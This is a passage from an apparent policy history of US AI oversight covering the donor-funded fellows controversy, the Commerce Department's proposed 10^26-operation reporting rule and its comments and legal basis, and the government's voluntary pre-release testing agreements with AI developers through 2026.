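The complaint about donors paying officials began with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2022 Politico reported that he was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the 1970 act early the next year. AI safety groups became the main target in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

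Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. "That is a conflict of interest," he said, describing the fellows as staff the AI industry had inserted into Congress.

Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI industry. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its grantmakers, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. The foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the foundation or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic stake into philanthropy. In 2025 he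 transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner.

These replies mostly deal with the suspicion of profit and do not answer Stretton's wider objection, which applies even to a donor who owns no shares. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously and paid for people who would advise the government on AI. Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned down donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. But Stretton's standard, applied strictly, would stop almost any foundation with opinions about technology from funding technology fellows. Levine and Zwetsloot both mentioned TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which fund similar posts.

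David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and thought that paying fellows through Horizon obscured where the money came from. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's funds still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not say. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, the other foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon also had unrelated donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

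Federal law is looser than Stretton's standard. It normally forbids officials to take a salary for government work from anyone but the government, but secondees are exempt because the 1970 act provides for shared costs. A separate criminal statute bars officials, including secondees, from working on a "particular matter" in which they or their employer has a financial interest. Cui and colleagues explain that the term excludes broad policy questions affecting a large and diverse group, but can include action aimed at a small, identifiable class. A reporting rule for the few companies able to train a model with more than 10^26 operations might count. But the financial interest must belong to the official, a close relation or partner, or an organisation the official is connected with, so a donor's investments do not count. A secondee whose nonprofit employer relied on Moskovitz's money could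 probably have worked on rules for Anthropic without breaking the law.

In July 2024 Ted Cruz raised the charge in letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. In the Commerce letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz noted that agencies had finished all the 180-day tasks in Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He suggested that secondees might have done the rest of the work, and asked for their names, offices, duties and agreements by 15 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the letters and linked them to GAO's warning that nobody was tracking secondments.

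Cruz's request was reasonable, but his inference was weak. He listed other ways an agency could have met the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or adding to existing employees' duties. He cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, and concluded that large AI companies were steering policy from the inside. That does not follow, because a foundation's fellow is not a company's employee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* went further and raised the possibility that agencies were using the act to hire "Big Tech AI employees", whom the act does not cover.

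In a footnote to his letter, Cruz named two officials with company backgrounds: Christiano, whom he wrongly called the head of AISI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. He did not claim there that an outside employer was paying either of them.

### Placement, shared views and changed decisions

Critics tended to treat as one three claims that need different evidence. The first is that funders helped put people into government, which nobody disputes. The second is that those people shared their funders' views. The third is that the people they placed changed what the government did.

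The evidence on whether fellows shared Open Philanthropy's views is mixed. Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later page on the fellowship did not mention shared interests, and Zwetsloot denied screening applicants for their beliefs. One member of the first class went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on fairness in government technology, a subject far removed from human extinction. The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, and it counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

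A programme on AI and biosecurity presumably still attracts people who worry about both more than the average official does. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the wider network was "so homogenous in their ideology" and would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. The list of fellows does not support her claim of homogeneity. The 2023 order still addressed present harms, with long sections on civil rights and privacy.

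Buchanan and Christiano shared much of Open Philanthropy's concern about advanced AI, but they had formed their views over years of work in the field.

There is much less evidence that the fellows changed decisions. Two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on a plan to license AI developers, which Congress did not pass. The question was fair because that fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

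In the executive branch, the closest link to the 2024 measures is a Horizon fellow at BIS. The Washington Examiner reported that this fellow, a data scientist, studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks and later received an offer to stay in government. The newspaper did not connect the fellow to the reporting rule.

Buchanan's work on chip exports is the exception. Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the policy, so he surely affected it. But by then he was a White House official doing a job the president's staff had given him. Calling the result outside influence would require evidence that he put a funder's wishes above theirs, or that they would have chosen differently without him.

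The other placements most likely affected how much the agencies could do. Cui and colleagues note that White House officials had called workforce problems "one of the biggest barriers" to carrying out the 2023 order. The Commerce Department was asking Congress for 33 more NIST posts for AI research, standards and testing. Without borrowed experts, agencies would probably have carried out some of Biden's instructions later or less well, or relied more on the companies for technical knowledge. Even complete answers to Cruz's questions would not have established how much influence the secondees had, because he asked who they were and what work they had but did not ask for the drafts or advice they had written.

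## The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule

BIS began collecting information from AI companies in January 2024 through a compulsory survey. That September, it proposed a rule that would have replaced the survey with quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule.

### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. At a Hoover Institution event the same day, Raimondo said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results. Her description was much broader than the 2023 order, whose threshold of 10^26 operations was above the training compute of nearly every model then in use.

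The public learned very little about the survey. LawAI noted in July 2024 that the department had released almost nothing about the reporting requirements beyond a few remarks and social media posts. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) referred to the survey as a "pilot survey".

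The best clue to what the BIS survey asked is a complaint from SIIA (2024), a trade body for nearly 400 software and information companies. SIIA told BIS that it should ask whether companies had the right safeguards and focus less on the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment. It also said that outside evaluators were not usually in a position to decide whether a model was fit for release. SIIA did not quote the survey, but it had evidently heard from companies that had seen it. If its complaints describe the actual questions, BIS had asked about more than the 2023 order listed, including what would make a company pause development or deployment.

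### Who had to report

The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 applied to any US citizen or permanent resident, any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS defined a company broadly enough to include universities, research centres and any other organised group. In practice two triggers would have excluded almost all of them. A covered person had to notify BIS of:

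- any training run using more than 10^26 operations; or
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The first trigger applied to any AI model, whether or not it met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, for which the threshold was lower, at 10^23.

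BIS had changed the definition of a cluster. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) quotes the original wording, which covered machines in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-site requirement. The higher speed would probably have excluded many clusters of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which typically used links of 200 gigabits per second. Dropping the single-site requirement could have brought in clusters spread over several buildings. BIS did not explain either change, but it had clearly reconsidered the order's technical conditions and still kept the 10^26 threshold.

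The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training in 2024. As BIS instructed, this figure counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and excludes "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed. At that rate, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so about 50,500 are enough. A cluster of A100s would need about 320,000 chips at 16 bits.

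BIS did not specify a precision, so it was unclear whether a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI announced the same month exceeded the threshold. The cluster's peak was about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, just under the threshold, but nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits.

### One company's filing

Companies would have emailed notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have covered the quarter that had just ended and anything planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions.

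This example assumes that the rule was in force in 2025 and that a company rented a cluster exactly at the threshold for a training run starting on 1 June. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large run might use 40% of the cluster's peak, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate it would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table follows the company's filing. BIS had no deadline for sending questions, so the dates for its messages are invented.

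| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company notifies BIS of everything it plans up to 15 October, including the June run |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The company's answers are due, after 30 days |
| 1 June | Training begins |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete |
| 24 June | The revised answers are due, after 14 days; BIS can keep sending them back on the same terms |
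| 30 June | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 1 July | BIS asks the company to clarify an answer |
| 8 July | The clarification is due, after 7 days, unless the company asks for an extension and gets one |
| 15 July | The company's next notice covers the finished run, and BIS can send new questions |
| 15 October 2025 to 15 April 2027 | The company sends seven quarterly statements that it has nothing to report, provided it starts nothing else above a threshold |

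The company would send its first set of answers before it had a model to test. BIS would ask for the red-team results in July and probably receive them in August at the earliest. The company could release the model before then without breaking the rule.

A company that changed its plans just after a deadline could give BIS even less warning. If it decided on 16 April to train for 29 days from 1 May, it would finish on 30 May but not have to notify BIS until 15 July.

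### What BIS could ask and what it could not do

The 2023 order required BIS to ask companies about their training activities, model weights and red-team results, along with the related security and safety measures. BIS added "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The Federal Register text lists this among the order's requirements, but the order does not include it. BIS could also ask about subjects outside the list.

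BIS promised to treat all the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act. A report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore have reached officials, but normally not the public or other developers.

Like the order's reporting requirement, the rule set no safety standards, required no tests and gave BIS no power to delay a training run or block a release. The press release nonetheless said that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". To act on a report, officials would have needed another legal power or the company's cooperation.

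### BIS's reasons and estimates

Because BIS was using a defence statute, it had to connect the reports to the defence industry. It noted that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft and tanks more accurate, remove noise from intercepted signals and detect cyberattacks. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all these products, and that foreign competitors were working on the same thing. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, and what kind, to decide whether to encourage more development.

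Supplying the defence industry is a conventional reason for an industrial survey and has little to do with AI safety. BIS's other reasons, about unreliable or poorly guarded models and their use by enemies, were closer to the 2023 order, and officials emphasised these dangers in public. The second paragraph of the press release described tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the proposal, called it a system for identifying "capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". BIS probably cited the defence industry more because of the statute it had to use than because of the concern that led to the rule.

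The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that BIS also hinted at further steps, including some to ensure that companies' models were "available to the defense industrial base". Few people seem to have worried about that phrase in 2024. It looks more important now that the Pentagon has threatened, in 2026, to use the same act to obtain Anthropic's models.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. If 15 companies reported, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per quarter.

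BIS's estimate implied an average of at least 333 hours per company, rising to 1,000 if only five companies had to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to need. The Chamber argued that even the total was too low, because a report would involve the teams responsible for data centres, modelling, testing, sales forecasts and legal advice. CCIA (2024), a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA agreed.

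They may well have been right, but none offered its own figure. Even if BIS's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, the whole industry would have needed only about 25 people. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported the rule, reasonably called the cost minimal compared with the cost of training a large model.

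### What the commenters wanted changed

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber did not ask it to drop the rule. CCIA said it appreciated BIS's efforts, and SIIA endorsed the order's general aims. All three mainly asked for fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA wanted them once or twice a year, and the Chamber only once. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

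Safety groups thought that quarterly reports left gaps. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI surpassing human abilities, supported the quarterly schedule but also wanted companies to report unexpected events between reports. For example, a company would notify BIS within a business week if it decided to start a large training run that it had not mentioned before. MIRI worried that companies might otherwise start risky runs just after filing. The worry was justified, because a cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak performance, could finish such a run well before the next report. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, wanted companies to report unforeseen abilities within a week of discovering them.

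Reporting twice a year, with prompt notice of unplanned training runs, might have met most of the concerns on both sides. BIS would have learned of the May run in the example sooner than under its quarterly schedule, and companies would have filed half as many routine reports. Annual reports would have been much less useful, since a company could plan, train and release a model between two of them.

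#### Thresholds

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, criticized the use of computing power to decide who should report. It wanted BIS to use model performance instead. It argued that a model trained with less computation could be more dangerous than a larger one, and noted that AISI's own draft guidelines assessed risk by capabilities.

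MIRI agreed that computing power was an imperfect measure. It wrote that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, well below the threshold. MIRI also noted that OpenAI's o1, released the day after BIS published the proposal, got better answers by using more computation after training, which the threshold did not count. It still found no better measure and asked BIS to update the threshold regularly. The Center for AI Policy also supported using computing power as a provisional threshold.

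The Center for Data Innovation was right to link a model's danger to its performance, but a performance threshold would not have worked for planned training runs, because nobody can measure a model's performance before training it. BIS could have used computing power as the trigger for reporting plans and added performance as a second trigger for finished models.

CCIA and SIIA were concerned that companies might count operations differently. They asked BIS to adopt principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. CCIA also found the definition of training unclear. BIS defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning, but did not explain whether a company should add a model's successive rounds of training together.

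#### Open models

The Center for Data Innovation also thought that the rule would be hard on open-source projects, where contributors work informally and nobody clearly owns the weights. BIS's broad definition of a company could have included a loose group of volunteers, but such a group was very unlikely to reach the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open American model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and Meta could easily have reported who developed it. Hugging Face (2024), which runs a popular website for sharing open models, also filed a comment on the rule.

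#### The questions

Chaudhry's most useful proposals concerned red-team results. Companies usually report averages, which can hide the one attempt in a hundred that succeeds, and that attempt is the one that matters when the risk is a biological weapon. Chaudhry therefore asked for raw data, including the odd results that testers discard, and for anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any ties to the company. Expertise matters because an amateur's failure to get dangerous instructions from a model does not show that a biologist would fail. The Future of Life Institute also wanted a confidential channel through which employees could tell BIS that their company's report was misleading.

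Some requests went far beyond the proposal. Chaudhry wanted BIS to keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chip makers on big sales and, later, checks built into the chips. MIRI wanted BIS to ask about each cluster's chips, power use and customers, and about who could shut the cluster down and how. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting off the electricity took three hours.

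MIRI openly said it wanted this information because the reports might be crucial for being able "to prevent or halt dangerous AI development". A critic who suspected that the reporting rule was a first step towards controlling AI could have quoted that statement. BIS's proposal contained no such plan. BIS never issued a final rule, so nobody knows which of these requests it would have accepted.

#### Keeping the answers safe

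Commenters who disagreed about most of the rule all thought email was a bad way to send the answers. SIIA warned that anyone who broke into an inbox might find both an encrypted report and the separate message with its password. It preferred an online portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency used for software security forms. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing service.

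CCIA and the Chamber also wanted BIS to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests. The Defense Production Act already gave confidential answers strong protection, so an explicit exemption would mostly have offered reassurance. MIRI proposed that BIS give the strictest protection to algorithmic secrets and the locations of model weights, but be able to share test results with AISI. The proposed rule did not mention AISI, although the institute had signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks earlier.

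Granting the Future of Life Institute's request for raw data would have made a leak more dangerous, because full records of attempts to get weapons advice from a model would be useful to anyone who stole them as well as to officials.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

The legal dispute was about how far the power to collect information under section 705 extends. The section lets the president decide what information is necessary, and LawAI thought this was probably enough to support the reporting requirement. The section does not require an emergency. At most, the information has to be relevant to national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A White House science committee had also listed safe and secure AI among the technologies important to national security.

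LawAI also replied to the complaint that safety is not production, arguing that testing is part of making any complicated product and that BIS had used section 705 for security questions before. For example, BIS's 2018 study of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport plane devoted more than ten pages to physical and computer security spending.

Mehra (2025) made the fullest case against the requirement in *Executive Orders on AI*, a January 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center. Mehra accepted that section 705 is worded broadly but argued that the president may use his discretion only for the act's own purposes, chiefly ensuring that the country can get the goods it needs for defence. Presidents had used the act for tangible things in short supply, such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Biden had based the order on vague harms such as bias, fraud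 and lost jobs. Mehra concluded that the information was really meant to help officials design future regulation.

A court might have found that last point persuasive, because several of BIS's questions would interest a regulator more than a military buyer. The argument about vague harms is much weaker. The passages Mehra quotes on discrimination, workers and the labelling of AI-generated content come from the order's opening statements of policy, whereas section 4.2 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The brief also does not discuss BIS's defence reasons, although BIS had set them out in detail four months before Mehra published it.

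Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in 2022 to a federal plan to change how the country generates electricity. Mehra had no figures for the cost of the AI requirements and relied on the likely expense of compliance, possible delays to products and the number of state AI bills. At an assumed $200 an hour, BIS's figure of 5,000 hours would cost the industry $1 million a year, so it would be odd to apply the doctrine to the reporting duty.

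In an earlier federal procurement case, an appeals court had required a clear connection between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra thought Trump could meet this test by requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses that foreign enemies might exploit. Mehra thereby conceded much of the dispute, because BIS had asked for security information partly for this reason. Mehra's examples of lawful measures also include requiring developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which would burden them more than a questionnaire.

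BIS probably had the power to send the survey. The permanent quarterly system was more open to challenge, because BIS's earlier surveys had been one-off studies. LawAI reported that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists had questioned the order's legality. But courts generally review a rule only once it is final, and BIS never finalized this one.

Some groups on both sides wanted Congress to settle the matter. The Center for AI Policy urged it to authorise the reports explicitly. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* recommended that Congress define the act's uses more narrowly and approve any new interpretation promptly.

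Lawyers had considered applying the act to AI well before Biden's order. In 2021 CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* concluded that the act's application to AI "can be substantial". CSET had ties to Matheny and Open Philanthropy, so the idea was circulating among the same people who later advised on the order. The report's suggestions included, according to LawAI, giving the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis and subsidising chip-making equipment, both of which are very different from requiring quarterly safety reports.

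### The end of the rule

BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the 2023 order, so after he won in November officials had little reason to hurry. They did finish another major AI rule in that time, the AI diffusion framework, an export rule of 15 January 2025. Five days later Trump revoked the order that the reporting rule depended on.

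The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never issued a final version of the rule. In November 2024 AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted. In February 2026 an online tracker still classed it as a proposed rule and linked it to no final rule. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes no practical difference to companies.

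The rule lapsed just as developers were beginning to cross its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first models trained with more than that.

### Later uses of the threshold

The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order. The diffusion framework used it to decide which model weights needed an export licence. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the framework's restrictions as the first of their kind. BIS relied on export control law for the framework, so the argument about the Defense Production Act did not affect it. The licence requirement applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private, and it went further than the reporting rule by restricting what a company could do with its own model.

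The Trump administration soon abandoned this use of the threshold too. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the framework, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

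The threshold lasted longer in state law. California's legislature had already used it in SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, while BIS was still taking comments. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

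SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other major changes, which settles a question BIS had left open. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California law requires more than BIS had proposed. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which would have stayed confidential under BIS's rule. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law protects employees who report catastrophic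 risks. Like BIS's proposal, it does not require companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the number.

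## The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI wanted to test companies' models itself, and on 29 August 2024 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it. Under the reporting rule that BIS proposed two weeks later, officials would only have read about tests that companies had run on their own models. The testing agreements needed no rulemaking or public comment, and they remained in place after the 2023 order ended.

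### What the companies agreed to

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding with AISI. According to NIST, the memoranda give AISI access to major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies also agreed to research together how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the UK AISI.

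The public knows little else about the terms. A NIST spokesperson said the agency would not share the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models counted as "major", how long AISI would have with each one, who would see the results, or whether AISI would get a version without the usual safeguards. These details largely determine what a test can find. A tester with three days and the same chat window as any customer will probably miss things that a tester with a month and a model without those safeguards would catch.

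Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since a memorandum might refer to unannounced products. But it is hard to see how knowing the minimum testing period could have helped a competitor.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what each side intends to do and can't be enforced in court. AISI had no regulatory powers, and NIST announced no duty to delay a release during testing, no penalty for withholding a model and no standard that a model had to meet. If AISI had found a week before a launch that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, it could have warned the company, suggested a fix and alerted other officials, but as far as outsiders know, the company could still have launched on schedule.

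Fear of embarrassment might have stopped the company, but only if the public was likely to hear about the warning. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. They also did not cover other frontier developers, including Google and Meta.

### How the agreements came about

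The companies had been moving towards government testing for more than a year. In July 2023, they promised the White House outside testing before release, but not testing by the government. That November, at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The 2024 agreements gave AISI a practical way to carry out much the same idea.

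The UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and shared the results with the US AISI, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. A partnership the two institutes had signed in April allowed this. The US AISI therefore already had findings about one Anthropic model before the August agreement gave it direct access and a say in what to test.

OpenAI's agreement became public in stages. At the start of August, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it was working with AISI on early access to its next foundation model. In late July, five senators had written to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices and asked, among other things, whether it would let federal agencies test its next model before release. NIST had also hinted at talks with developers before the signing, so the senators probably did not start the negotiations, but their letter may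 well have affected when Altman mentioned them.

### What each side wanted

The government probably wanted the agreements because AISI could not examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent. In announcing the agreements, NIST credited the 2023 order and the companies' earlier commitments to the White House.

Anthropic's stated reason for its agreement was the institute's expertise. Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then its head of policy, told MeriTalk that this "wide expertise" would help to test models rigorously before widespread deployment. That somewhat overstated the expertise of an institute less than ten months old. But AISI could call on other parts of the government, and officials who work on nuclear weapons know things that no AI company can legally find out for itself. Anthropic had also already given a model to the UK AISI without any American agreement, which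 is consistent with its stated reason.

OpenAI's motives look more mixed. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at a national level". California's legislature was passing SB 1047, the state safety bill, that same week. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill a week earlier, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. A federal testing agreement supported that argument. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also put the agreements in the context of the push for regulation and the California bill.

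The bill is a much weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision. After Wiener amended it, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a company that wanted to use a federal agreement to defeat the bill would be unlikely to write that.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests it valued the testing, as long as the government did not control its releases. By August 2026 it was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News. Two months earlier it had objected when the government limited one of its launches.

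#### The part played by outside advisers

Neither NIST's announcement nor the statements Altman and Clark made that day mention an outside adviser. This is weak evidence that there were none, because agencies rarely thank advisers in press releases.

The closest known link between the agreements and the outside expert networks is Paul Christiano, AISI's head of AI safety, who had past ties to both companies. He presumably knew better than almost anyone else at NIST what kind of access to ask for. But by then he worked for the government, and both companies had backed government testing at Bletchley months before he arrived.

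Jeff Alstott of RAND had recommended independent review, which Biden left out of the order. The agreements provided a weak version of it, with no power to hold back an unsafe model. But outside testing was a common idea by 2024, and the companies themselves had endorsed it, so there is much less reason to credit outside influence for the agreements than for the reporting requirement, which RAND helped to draft.

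### The case for voluntary access

The first advantage of the agreements was speed. AISI signed them ten months after Biden's order, before BIS had published even a draft of its rule. A statute requiring government tests would have taken longer, and Congress might not have passed one.

Cooperation can also produce better tests. Developers frequently give the government models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which describes the later agreements of May 2026. Evaluators need these versions to find out what a model can do, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order required and have its lawyers dispute everything else. It would have good reason to resist handing over a model without safeguards, which would be dangerous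 if it leaked.

Joint research also gives the government access to the people who built the model. They know how to get the best performance out of it, which matters because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can be worse than no test if officials rely on its results.

A weakness of these agreements is that a company decides whether to sign, helps set the terms and can leave. Careless developers also have less reason to volunteer than careful ones. The Congressional Research Service similarly said that the voluntary review Trump ordered in 2026 could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

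So far, companies staying out of the agreements have been a bigger problem than companies leaving them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still taking part in May 2026. But it took more than 20 months for AISI and its successor to announce agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. During that time, xAI released Grok 3 without any announced agreement that would have let the government test the model first. Under BIS's rule, xAI would at least have had to report the training run.

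### From AISI to CAISI

The agreements survived Trump's revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 because they depended on the companies' consent, not the order. AISI looked less secure. At an awards ceremony that May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

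In June 2025 Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its new duties included making voluntary agreements with developers, as the research policy group SSTI noted. It also had to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure that the United States dominated international AI standards. These last two duties were a considerable change of tone from AISI's work with the British to suggest safety improvements.

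After the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it went on evaluating models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

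CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements. On 5 May 2026 it announced that they now reflected Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it did not list the changes. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda.

The same announcement introduced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government can take part. NIST said the tests cover national security capabilities and risks, which is narrower than the "safety risks" of 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That figure seems to include evaluations done after release, so it does not show how often officials tested models before release.

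CAISI was doing this work on a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a former Anthropic employee as director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, approved the May announcement and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST then took over as acting director.

By November the administration had renamed the centre again, as CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre's main role as being the industry's point of contact for testing. In August, Congress had begun asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre still publishes some material, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra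 ability that a person gains from using AI. Such a guide is useful to other evaluators, but it does not reveal what the government found in any company's model.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

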